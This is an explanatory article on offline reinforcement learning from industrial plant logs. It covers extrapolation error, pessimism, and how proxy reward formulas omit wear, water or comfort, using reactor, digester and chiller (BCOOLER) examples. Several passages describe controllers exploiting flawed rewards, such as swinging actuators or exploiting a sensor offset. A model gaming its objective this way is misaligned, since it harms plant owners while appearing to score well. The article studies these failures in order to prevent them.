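# Flawed rewards and value overestimation in offline reinforcement learning from plant logs

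## Learning a controller from plant records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting, receiving a numerical score after each action, and adjusting its choices to raise the total. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning only from previously collected data, with no further contact with the system. Industrial plants already have such data because they record their own operation. A controller trained on these records reads the sensors and sets valves, feeds and temperatures.

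*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained a controller on the records of coal-fired generating units and deployed it in four Chinese power stations, where human operators adjusted combustion on its recommendations. This approach has two weaknesses. The controller can predict excellent results from actions that nobody ever took. The score it maximises is also a formula that an engineer wrote after the records were made, and it may leave out things the plant's owners care about.

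### What a plant log holds

A plant log is the time-stamped record of a plant's sensor readings, settings, and the actions that operators or automatic controllers took. It is usually kept in a data historian, which MITRE's security reference entry *Data Historian* describes as a system for storing telemetry, events, alerts and alarms. The usual readers of this data are engineers and business analysts.

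Such logs can be very large. Zhan and colleagues started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables, recorded over one to two years. They merged sensors that monitored much the same thing and controls that moved together, which left 100 to 170 readings and 30 to 50 controls, depending on the plant. With one row every 20 to 30 seconds, the log held one to two million rows. They discarded older data because equipment changes and wear had altered the plant. The log still had gaps because parts of a boiler are too hot and highly pressurised for sensors to capture everything.

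*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) simulates a smaller system, a reactor in which a raw material, the monomer, turns into polymer and gives off heat. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) tests a successor method on the same reactor. A start-up begins at 350 K with no polymer, and the controller has to bring the polymer concentration to 100 kg per cubic metre while holding that temperature. Every 30 minutes it chooses the temperature of the coolant around the vessel and the feed rate of the initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. A run lasts 100 hours, or 200 decisions, and the log holds 100 runs.

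Each of the 20,000 rows gives the time, the concentrations and temperature, their distance from target, and the two settings. The log is cleaner than a real plant's would be. It even includes the concentrations of initiator and of radicals, the reactive fragments that keep the reaction going. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) withheld both concentrations from the controller in their version of the reactor.

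A log's behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in it. In a real plant, this is some mixture of operators, fixed rules and automatic controllers, and usually nobody can write it down. The reactor log comes from proportional-integral controllers, a standard industrial type that reacts to the current error and the accumulated error. Durkin and colleagues chose the controllers' tunings at random for each run, so the log contains both cautious and aggressive start-ups.

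The controller may set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 K, but in all 100 runs the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, so more than 96% of the permitted range is missing from the log. Coverage is how well a log represents a given state and action, and an action with no coverage is unlogged. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives one strict version of the coverage requirement, under which the behaviour policy must have had some chance of choosing every action that the new controller might choose. A coolant temperature of 380 K fails that test at any point in the start-up. A setting of 342 K may pass it late in a run but fail it in some unusual condition early on, because coverage depends on both the state and the action.

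### Why plants rule out trial and error

A program that learns by trial and error starts out acting badly. This is harmless in a game, but Durkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to run partly trained controllers on a production plant, for reasons of both safety and money. In their reactor, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, and they put the onset of thermal runaway at about 365 K, only 15 K above the target. Smaller mistakes still produce material that nobody can sell. Fusion researchers face a similar problem. Experiments on a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, are costly and risky, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) uses historical data from one instead.

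A controller could instead be trained in a simulator, but accurate dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain and slow to run, and a controller that does well in one may do worse on the real process. Zhan and colleagues thought it impossible to build a high-fidelity simulator of their power plants because the boilers were complex and some measurements were missing. They fitted an approximate one to the log instead and treated its output with suspicion, which seems right because a simulator fitted to a log is least reliable where the log has little data.

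The case for offline learning is weaker where a good model of the process exists. Model predictive control, the established method, uses such a model to plan ahead, and the HOFLON paper cites polyethylene plants where it cut the time needed to switch between products by 25 to 50%. Offline learning is for the many plants that have years of records but no such model. Another reason to learn from logs, according to the HOFLON paper, is that the experienced operators who carry out start-ups by hand are retiring, and their skill survives mainly in those records. Jiang and Xie also point out that a log can come from normal operation, without any change in how people make decisions.

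### State, action, reward and value

Every half hour, the reactor is in some state s, which consists of the concentrations, the temperature, and their distances from target. The controller takes an action a, which for simplicity can be just the coolant temperature. Thirty minutes later the reactor is in a new state s', and the change is partly random. In the teaching example in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), a high coolant flow lowers the temperature by one level nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

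The reward r is a number that scores the step. Process engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, so a finished controller is a policy.

Because an action now affects the reactor for hours, the learner maximises a sum of future rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying the next step's reward by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Chan and colleagues use γ = 0.9. With half-hour steps, a reward five hours ahead counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value, and a reward one day ahead about 0.6%. Damage that shows up after a week has practically no influence on the controller, even if the reward formula includes it.

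The Q-value Q(s, a) is the predicted discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a specified policy from then on. The critic is the fitted model that predicts Q-values. With a perfect critic, a controller would only need to compare the Q-values of all possible coolant temperatures in the current state and choose the temperature with the highest Q-value.

### The Bellman target and extrapolation error

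The usual way to train a critic relies on a simple identity. The value of acting now equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state onwards. For each row of the log, the training procedure therefore computes a target,

r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum runs over all actions a' available in the next state, and then adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) moves towards it. This is the Bellman target, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

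For the target, the log supplies s, a and s', which determine the reward, but it does not supply the action a'. To find the maximum over a', the procedure needs a Q-value for every coolant temperature from 280 to 400 K. No run used the great majority of these temperatures, so the critic can only extrapolate their Q-values.

In an invented example, a row has a reward of 40, and the best logged setting in the next state, 342 K, is truly worth 300. The target should be 40 + 0.9 × 300 = 310. But the critic has no data near 390 K and predicts a value of 420 there, although that setting would actually send the reactor into runaway. The target uses the highest predicted value, so it becomes 40 + 0.9 × 420 = 418. The critic then learns too high a value for the ordinary action in this row.

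*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error, meaning the critic's error on actions with little or no coverage. The critic's estimates for these actions need not be too high on average, but taking a maximum selects the ones that are, which turns scattered errors into steady overestimation. A learner with access to the plant would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but a learner limited to a fixed log can't make that correction.

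Their experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and a standard learning algorithm. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data accumulated. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from a trained expert, and the learner still drifted from the expert's actions while its value estimates diverged.

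Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, called the same problem "bootstrapping error". Bootstrapping means using a critic's own predictions as training targets, and they traced how the error spreads from one state to another during training. In their tests on a simulated running robot, the predicted values were enormous while the actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not help. This is a problem for plants because another year of logs from the same operators doing the same things adds rows but little new coverage.

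Chan and colleagues train their critic on the sums of rewards that the logged runs collected, instead of on a Bellman target. But every half-hour their controller still searches the whole permitted range for the highest-scoring action, so extrapolation error returns when it chooses an action.

### The missing reward column

A plant historian records what happened but has no column for how good the outcome was. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a matching formal setting, in which a dataset of states, actions and next states has no rewards until somebody adds labels. In a plant, an engineer usually writes a reward formula over the logged indicators and applies it to every row. The HOFLON log has a reward column only because the simulation script calculated the rewards and appended them.

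Writing the formula means making choices. Zhan and colleagues gave combustion efficiency a weight of 0.8 and the reduction of nitrogen oxides a weight of 0.2, on the grounds that efficiency is the main concern of many power plants. They handled safety limits separately, with weights from expert opinion. The reactor has had three different rewards in three papers. The HOFLON formula rewards closeness to the targets and progress towards them, and subtracts a penalty for abrupt changes in the settings. In the action-correction paper there is no such penalty, but thermal runaway costs 1,000 points. Chan and colleagues use

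r = 50(exp(−ε/0.05²) − ε) + 5000(ε_prev − ε),

where ε is the sum of the squared errors in concentration and temperature, each scaled, and ε_prev is its value one step earlier. This version charges nothing for moving the coolant temperature up and down. A small penalty on moves enters only when the controller selects an action, and the authors report actuator activity separately.

The true reward is a score for what the owners want, and it includes wear, risk and every other cost, even those nobody wrote down. Usually nobody observes it in full. The learner maximises a formula called the proxy reward. The reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given state and action.

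This error can be large. Under the reward formula of Chan and colleagues, a reactor exactly on both targets earns 50 points per step, and a reactor at the right concentration but at 365 K, roughly where runaway begins, still earns about 24. That proxy reward is far too high, since no plant manager would rate the hotter condition half as good as normal operation. A critic might in principle learn the danger from what happened next in the log, but the hottest of the 100 logged runs peaked at 360.3 K, so the log has no data on what happens at 365 K.

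Reward exploitation is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A controller would be doing this if it swung the coolant by several kelvin every half-hour to stay slightly closer to target, and the wear on valves and pumps cost more than the extra precision was worth. Extrapolation error, by contrast, is a wrong prediction of the proxy reward, and data on the missing actions would correct it. Reward exploitation can occur even when the critic predicts the proxy reward perfectly, because the fault is in the reward formula.

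### Pessimism

The standard remedy for extrapolation error is pessimism, which means any method that discourages or prevents the policy from choosing poorly covered actions. Conservative Q-learning lowers the critic's values for such actions, and implicit Q-learning trains the critic without evaluating them, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026). Chan and colleagues subtract a multiple of the critic's own uncertainty from each predicted value.

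All of these methods respond to the log's coverage, and none uses information about the true reward. They may still help when the reward formula is flawed. If the worst reward errors lie at extremes such as 365 K, a controller that stays close to the log will rarely reach those extremes. But such a controller may appear to behave well mainly because the operators did, and the flaw will still be in the formula if somebody later relaxes the pessimism or adds more varied data. Pessimism also gives little reason to avoid actions that the formula overrates if the log covers them. It is therefore unclear whether pessimism limits reward exploitation or only hides it.

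## Preparing the reward and checking which actions the log covers

Before training starts, an engineer has to add the missing reward column to the plant log and find out which actions the log covers. Mistakes in either job are easy to miss, because a critic can closely fit a poor reward or a log with very little variety.

### Writing the reward

Operators at a wastewater plant in the south-eastern United States decide each day how much sludge, grease and food waste to feed into its five digesters, heated tanks in which microbes turn the waste into biogas. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) trained a feeding policy offline on 2.7 years of output from a simulator they had calibrated to the plant, then evaluated it against a year of the plant's own records.

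The first step is to choose indicators. Yunus and colleagues took biogas production as the goal and two readings as warnings: the pH, and the ratio of volatile fatty acids to alkalinity, which rises as a digester turns sour. The core of their daily reward is

r = B − 2U,

where B is the day's biogas in standard deviations above or below the average. U is 1 if the acid ratio exceeds 0.3 or the pH leaves the range 6.8 to 8.0, and 0 otherwise. The full version has further terms, including one for smooth feeding. Some plants have a more obvious indicator. At a copper mine, a controller had to regulate the concentration of slurry leaving a settling tank, and *Controlling partially observed industrial system* (2025) scores it by the error from the target concentration, which fell by more than 12%.

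Laboratory results need to be aligned in time. Suppose an operator takes a digester sample at 8:00 on Monday and the laboratory reports its acidity on Tuesday afternoon. The result belongs in Monday's reward because it describes Monday's digester. It must be left out of the state for Tuesday morning's decision because nobody had it then. Otherwise, the controller learns to rely on information it will lack in operation. Yunus and colleagues assumed instant, noise-free measurements and list this assumption among their study's limitations.

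Their plant records also lacked 30 to 40% of the values, which they estimated from the other readings. The estimates of the sludge's solids content were poor, explaining only about a third of the variation (R² = 0.35). They warn that filling gaps this way can smooth over short disturbances, which the penalty in the reward is meant to catch. It seems wise to flag every row whose reward depends on an estimated value.

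Yunus and colleagues gave the instability penalty a weight of 2 because a soured digester costs far more than a little extra gas is worth. Under the core formula, an unstable day with gas production 2.5 standard deviations above average still scores 0.5, which is higher than the 0 for an ordinary stable day. The penalty is also the same for an acid ratio of 0.31 as for one of 0.9. Because training treated every day as the end of an episode, the learner did not account for later rewards, so the penalty of 2 has to cover all the later losses from a soured digester.

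The last step is to list what the reward formula leaves out and where evidence of each omission might appear, such as in maintenance orders, water bills or customer complaints. The list will be incomplete, but it gives the engineer places to look when a trained controller behaves oddly.

### Wrong weights

A reward can contain the right terms but weight them badly. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026), the reward for a household heat pump adds up electricity in euros, compressor wear at €0.0133 per start, and discomfort in kelvin-hours, all with a weight of 1. One degree outside the comfort range for one hour therefore counts as much as €1 of electricity or 75 compressor starts. An engineer can check the electricity price against a bill and the wear charge against repair costs, but the weight given to discomfort is a judgement about the people in the house.

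The learner maximises the reward "exactly as written", according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) control. The review warns that reward weights may not transfer from one building to another, and cites a team that repeated its experiments under different reward functions for this reason.

An engineer can do something similar with a log by scoring the same days under several plausible weightings and showing experienced operators the days whose rank changes. The operators can spot wrong weights when a bad day gets a good score, so this only works if the log contains bad days. In the digester's year of records, the acid ratio was too high on nine days (2.46%) and the pH was out of range on six (1.64%).

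A weight can also be wrong on only one side of a target. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for the valves that heat and cool rooms, with weights of 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy. Its reward penalises energy use above a target but gives no bonus for use below it, because the controller could earn that bonus by closing a valve and letting the room become uncomfortable. The comfort penalty reaches its maximum when a room is 2 °C off, so a large enough bonus would have outweighed it however uncomfortable the room became.

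Another option, described in the HVAC review, is to enforce a requirement as a hard constraint instead of including it in the reward. Musgrave and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, kept the constraints in the reward but gave them priority. They report electricity savings of up to 28% over a reactive rule-based method at an Australian university, with minimal constraint violations.

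### Omitted costs

Rewards most often omit wear. The reactor start-up reward of Chan and colleagues, for example, has no actuation cost. In the digester study, one comparison controller chose the feed that maximized the next step's predicted biogas minus a stability penalty. Its predicted output was 29% above the simulator's figure for historical operation, but its feed rates swung sharply from day to day. Yunus and colleagues considered it unfit for use, partly because constant switching would quickly wear out valves, actuators and pumps. An engineer can catch this problem months before the wear shows up in maintenance records by comparing the number and size of a new controller's moves with those in the log.

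Fouling, the buildup of scale, biofilm and dirt on heat exchangers and membranes, is slower still and makes them less efficient. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes it in chillers, the machines that cool water for air-conditioning in large buildings. Chiller performance falls over months or years and recovers at once when the heat exchanger is cleaned. In a log, this appears as a slow rise in the energy needed per unit of cooling, followed by a sudden drop. A reward computed every few minutes can include the extra energy, but the increase comes too late to influence the learner. According to the review *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, some controllers for membrane plants optimise fouling and energy together, although many of these have run only on mathematical models.

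A reward can also easily leave out quality outside working hours. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) uses a reward for a simulated building that sets the comfort penalty to zero whenever the building is empty, whatever the temperature. This is reasonable for an office that is warm again by morning, but less reasonable if the building contains anything that a cold night could damage. A factory's reward has the same gap if the laboratory tests only what the day shift makes. The engineer should plot the unscored hours separately, because the reward will not reflect any problems in them.

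Comparing a new reward with published ones will not reveal an omission they all share. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* puts cooling at 30 to 40% of the energy used in a typical data centre, so energy is a natural thing to reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts and found none that accounted for water withdrawal or for the carbon emitted in making the equipment.

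### Stand-in measures

Sometimes the log doesn't include the quantity the reward should measure, so the engineer uses a related one. Thermal comfort depends on humidity and air movement as well as temperature. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses temperature alone in its reward because the test system had no sensors for the other two. The reward has no penalty between 20 and 26 °C, so a humid room at 25 °C scores the same as a dry one at 22 °C.

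The simulated buildings in *PIRS* (2026) did not provide the indoor air temperature, so the comfort formula uses the outdoor temperature instead. *PIRS* justifies this as the best single reading available and notes that it exaggerates discomfort in the hottest and coldest months. A more basic problem is that heating and cooling actions cannot change the outdoor temperature.

A stand-in that is off by the same amount everywhere does little harm, because the ranking of policies stays the same. The danger is an error that varies with the controller's actions. To check for this, the engineer can measure the real quantity for a few weeks and plot the stand-in's error against the plant's settings.

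### Faulty and drifting sensors

Even a correct reward formula gives wrong rewards if its inputs are wrong. In their chiller data, Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. They recalculated some of the bad values and dropped the rest from the training set. A stuck sensor is particularly harmful when the reward scores closeness to a target, because a reading stuck near the target earns a high reward even when the true value is far from it.

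Drift is harder to see because each reading looks reasonable. Luo and colleagues found it by comparing two sensors that should agree. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be about as warm as the water in the common supply pipe, so a plot of one reading against the other should follow the diagonal. At their site, the points lay off the diagonal and then jumped when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors. If the reward is computed from such a reading, identical operation gets different rewards before and after the calibration, and the critic will learn to associate the difference with whatever else changed.

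### Counting settings and measuring distance

All these checks test a reward only where the log has data. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines a proxy reward as one that needs to correlate with the true reward only on the states and actions that some reference policy visits, so the two may differ without limit elsewhere. If the reference policy is the plant's behaviour policy, a reward that matches the operators' judgement on every logged day may still be badly wrong for a setting that nobody used.

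Plant logs often cover a narrow range of actions. *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm* (2025) notes that industrial processes mostly run in a regulatory mode under basic controllers, so representative historical data are hard to get.

The simplest way to check coverage is to divide the log into operating conditions, such as bands of load and outdoor temperature, and count the distinct settings of each control within each band. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of factory scheduling, measures coverage by the number of unique state-action pairs. With raw sensor readings, nearly every row would count as a unique pair, so the bands are necessary.

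Counting the actions within each condition can reveal gaps that a count over the whole log misses. The controller in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* started from 1,440 records of a rule that set the supply water to 350 K between 06:00 and 19:00 and to 315 K otherwise. The log contains two settings but only one in each of these periods, so it is impossible to separate the effect of hotter water from the effect of daytime using those records.

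A count doesn't show whether a setting is just outside the logged range or far outside it, so the next check measures distance. For a proposed state and action, the engineer rescales the variables so that kelvins and valve percentages are comparable, finds perhaps the ten nearest logged records, and averages the distances to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for a similar score that uses only actions, but advises including the state on real systems.

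The choice of distance between states matters. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) applied a nearest-neighbour model to a municipal water treatment plant and used a Laplacian distance, which treats two states as close if the process moves easily from one to the other.

An action's distance from logged actions is informative because a fitted critic usually varies smoothly. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the value a critic predicts for an unlogged action depends on its value for a logged action and the distance between the two, which limits how far the two predictions can differ. It doesn't limit how much the plant's response can differ, because a small change near a threshold can have a large effect.

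Sometimes checking one variable is enough to show that the training data doesn't cover the plant's conditions. The digester simulator produced sludge with 2.62 to 3.10% solids, whereas the real plant's sludge ranged from 2.38 to 4.51%. On 97.3% of the days in the test year, the solids content was outside the range that the policy had trained on. Yunus and colleagues estimated that the policy increased biogas production by 2.7%, but the probability that it increased production at all was only 0.524.

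Once there is a candidate controller, the engineer can ask how much of the log bears on it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training a classifier to tell logged state-action pairs from those that the candidate would produce in a learned model of the plant. The classifier's output gives each logged record a weight w, which is high if the candidate would visit that state and action much more often than the behaviour policy did. The effective sample size is then

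(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size of four records is 4 if their weights are equal and 1 if one record has all the weight. The procedure also includes checking the largest weights and the leverage scores, which are close to 1 when the critic's fit in some region depends on very few records. In the paper's worked example, a controller learns from 5,000 runs of random moves to cross a ten-by-ten grid.

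| Measure | Pass mark | 5,000 random runs | After 200 more targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th percentile of weights | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th percentile of leverage scores | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The pass marks are rules of thumb. In a plant, the 200 extra runs would mean letting the candidate controller operate the equipment with some random variation. Any errors in the learned model of the plant also carry over to the weights.

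*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* found that in scheduling, broad coverage mattered more than the quality of the logged solutions. It attributes this partly to the reward, which matched the real objective exactly. Few plants have such a reward, and when the reward is flawed, a more varied log also contains more actions that it overrates.

### Testing whether the critic responds to actions

A log may pass a rough count and still teach the critic nothing about the effect of an action. Suppose a rule runs one chiller when the cooling load is low and two when it is high. The action is then a function of the state, a = f(s), and on every row of the log

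Q(s, a) = Q(s, f(s)),

which depends on s alone. A critic that takes no account of the number of chillers can fit this log perfectly. If an engineer then asks what would happen with one chiller at high load, the critic gives the same answer as for two.

*From Data to Valves* describes a project that tried to forecast each room's response by looking up similar moments in past records. For some units, the forecast reproduced the correlation between hot rooms and open valves. The existing controller opened the valve because the room was hot, but a model that learns only the correlation may predict that opening the valve heats the room. For most units, changing the valve had no effect on the forecast, and the predicted energy use followed past consumption regardless of the action. The developers added physical and energy models for individual units.

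The test is to take a logged state, vary one setting across its range while holding every reading fixed, and plot the prediction. A flat line for a control that obviously matters is a failure, as is a slope in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues made this test systematic after their own critic failed it.

### BCOOLER's reward and constraints

BCOOLER was a chiller controller that Google, DeepMind and the building-management company Trane described in 2022. It ran at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both plants had previously used a fixed set of rules, the Sequence of Operations, to switch equipment on and off and choose its settings. BCOOLER instead chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, pump flows, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*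 (2026) points out that it adjusted the targets of trusted controllers rather than driving the equipment directly.

Its reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. This reward involved no late laboratory results and no weights. Everything else the owners cared about had to be expressed as constraints, and the team ended up with 59 on the actions and 24 on the observations, such as limits on water temperature. The developers had considered putting penalties in the reward, but found it very hard to get anyone to specify their values.

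The facility managers could tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they had never had to list the rules in advance, let alone write them as inequalities. One temperature limit turned out to consist of nested minimums and maximums over several measurements and some values the managers might change.

The first version of the list contained mistakes. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permissible action, so control went back to the old rules. At other times the developers saw the rule-based controller taking actions that the list didn't allow BCOOLER to take, and they worked with Trane to relax the constraints. In both cases the developers could tell from the controller's behaviour that the list was too strict. A forgotten constraint would have been much harder to notice, because BCOOLER would have used the extra freedom to save energy.

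At least one constraint made up for an omission in the reward, which did not penalize frequent chiller cycling. It allowed each chiller to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. The critic's estimates covered only the next 15 minutes, so the team used hand-written rules instead of the critic to decide how many chillers to run.

### A critic that predicted well without using the actions

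The historical log covered less than a year of operation under the Sequence of Operations. Because those rules were deterministic, many settings had the same value throughout. The critic had to predict average power use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading. Its prediction error on the log was low, but its predictions often stayed the same when the developers varied the actions, because it relied on the state alone.

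At each step, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 candidate actions, removed those it expected to break a constraint, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. If its predictions had not depended on the action, every candidate would have had the same predicted energy use, and BCOOLER would have had no basis for choosing among them.

BCOOLER did apply a form of pessimism, using an ensemble of ten neural networks as its critic and penalising candidate actions for which the networks' predictions differed. This probably gave little protection here. If the action doesn't affect any of the networks' predictions, those predictions differ by the same amount for every candidate, and the penalty doesn't change which one is chosen.

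The developers wrote "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of software. They started with relationships that HVAC experts expected, then confirmed them in historical data from comparable conditions. At a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), two chillers used more energy than one, while at 800 tons they used less. For each test, they took one logged state, changed one action, and compared the change in the prediction with the expected change. In another test, they raised and lowered the chiller temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit from 42 °F.

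A few dozen relationships and many logged states soon produced too many tests to read one by one. The team scaled the errors and averaged them into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new critic.

The team's first remedy was to cut the critic's inputs from the 176 available observations to 50. They started with the actions that directly affected each prediction, then added a handful of state readings that were informative and unlikely to confuse cause and effect. The inputs varied by prediction, because the flow in a pipe depends on far fewer things than total energy use does. Scores on the unit tests improved a good deal, and the team accepted that prediction error sometimes increased.

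Even so, the critic did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps consume a lot of power. The developers hypothesized that the old rules had tied the settings so closely to conditions that no model could separate their effects. They then discarded all the data from the rule-based controller and trained only on the data that BCOOLER had produced, about a tenth as much. BCOOLER made an exploratory choice 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day, and the team retrained it daily. A project limited to historical records cannot collect new data this way.

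Low prediction error on a log is weak evidence that a critic is sound, as BCOOLER's early critics show. It is no evidence that the reward is sound, because it measures only how well the critic predicts the proxy reward. The unit tests didn't check the reward either, because they compared predicted energy with expected energy.

### The live savings

The live trials lasted three months at each site. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days, and the analysts discarded the first two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. The team had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so it was a fairly strong baseline.

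These are impressive results for a working plant. Ullah and colleagues found that only 5 of their 28 data-centre control studies had reached physical hardware or a production site. However, it is unclear which of BCOOLER's repairs mattered. Weather and equipment changed too much for the team to test versions of the system side by side, and they report no experiments with individual parts removed.

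The savings are also measured in the proxy reward. One of BCOOLER's more effective strategies was to run the cooling towers harder, which reduced the load on the chillers and lowered total power use. Cooling towers work by evaporating water, and the reward did not include water, so any extra water use would not have lowered the reward. The evidence that occupants stayed comfortable is that the plant met its constraints most of the time, about as often as under the old rules.

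Luo and colleagues describe another discovery by BCOOLER. The supply water was not to exceed 45 °F, as measured by a master sensor. The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the master, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water that the master recorded as 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading to 45 °F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as a correction for miscalibration, which is right if the master sensor was accurate. If the master was reading 2 °F too low, BCOOLER was supplying water warmer than the managers allowed. The reward and the constraint readings would have been the same in either case.

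## How reward errors and value errors combine

A controller trained on a plant log compares actions only by the critic's estimates. An estimate can be high because the action is good, because the reward formula scores it too high, or because the critic overestimates its value where the log has no data. The estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show how much comes from each source.

### What a critic's estimate contains

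Suppose first that the log covers every action and the critic learns perfectly. Its estimate is then the discounted sum of future proxy rewards. Each proxy reward is the true reward plus the reward error, so this sum equals the true Q-value plus the discounted sum of future reward errors, written Q_e below. A real critic also mispredicts the proxy rewards, mainly where coverage is poor. This gives

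estimate(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_e(s, a) + x(s, a),

where x is the extrapolation error and every term assumes the same policy after the first action. Maximisation picks the action with the highest sum.

In a hypothetical reactor state, the usual coolant setting is worth 300, and the critic estimates it correctly. A hotter setting is truly worth 250. The reward formula omits some wear, which adds 30 to the hotter setting's estimate, and the critic's extrapolation adds another 40. The estimate is then 320, so the learner picks the hotter setting. With only one of the errors, the estimate would have been 280 or 290, and the learner would have picked the usual setting. An engineer who tested for each error separately might conclude that neither mattered.

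Researchers differ on how alike the two errors are. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) treats both as "proxy hacking", in which a policy maximises an imperfect proxy and ends up where that proxy is too high. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies flawed rewards and considers the resemblance to offline learning superficial, because the problem in offline learning is missing data, whereas the problem it studies is a wrong reward function. It leaves open whether offline methods could prevent reward exploitation.

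The sum above supports Dann and colleagues, since maximisation treats the two errors identically. But Laidlaw and colleagues have a point that the remedies differ. According to *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the error from missing data goes to zero as the learner gets more information about a state and action. If operators ran the hotter setting for a month, the new records would remove the value error of 40 but leave the reward error of 30.

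Live trials have the same limitation. A trial would expose the critic's overestimate, but if the reward formula is wrong, the trial produces the high score that the critic predicted, and the error goes uncorrected. To measure a reward error, someone has to judge the outcome without relying on the formula. Dann and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their method to learned rewards, where the error is unknown and has to come from human feedback.

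Large extrapolation errors are also easier to notice than reward errors. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, so a critic that predicts 400 must be wrong. A reward error does not produce impossible values like this, because the policy really does collect the proxy rewards.

### How a small error grows

If the formula overrates every step by δ, the discounted total is

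δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.1 per step adds up to a value error of 10. With the γ of 0.9 that Chan and colleagues used for their reactor, it would add up to only 1. The critic's errors accumulate in the same way. If the critic overshoots its Bellman target by δ everywhere, its estimate is too high by δ plus γ times the error in the next state's estimate, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ).

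Jiang and Xie give an exact version. The Bellman error is the gap between the critic's estimate and the correct target, and they prove that the error in a policy's predicted return is the average Bellman error over the states and actions the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Their result involves a single reward. With a proxy reward, the gap to the true target is the gap to the proxy target plus the reward error, so

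predicted return − true return = average of (Bellman error + reward error) / (1 − γ).

The average weights each condition by how often the new controller visits it, not by how often it appears in the log. An error in a condition that makes up 1% of the log therefore counts fully if the controller spends all its time there. The reward and value errors can also cancel. Pessimism lowers value estimates, so it may offset a reward formula that scores too high, but the size of the offset depends on the log's coverage and will match the reward error only by chance.

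A reward error that is the same size everywhere does not affect the choice of action, because it shifts every estimate equally. Errors do damage when they recur under one policy but not another. Suppose the reward formula overrates each half-hour of swinging the coolant by 0.1 and scores steady operation correctly. At γ = 0.99, this adds 10 to the estimated value of the swinging policy, enough to outweigh a fairly large real disadvantage.

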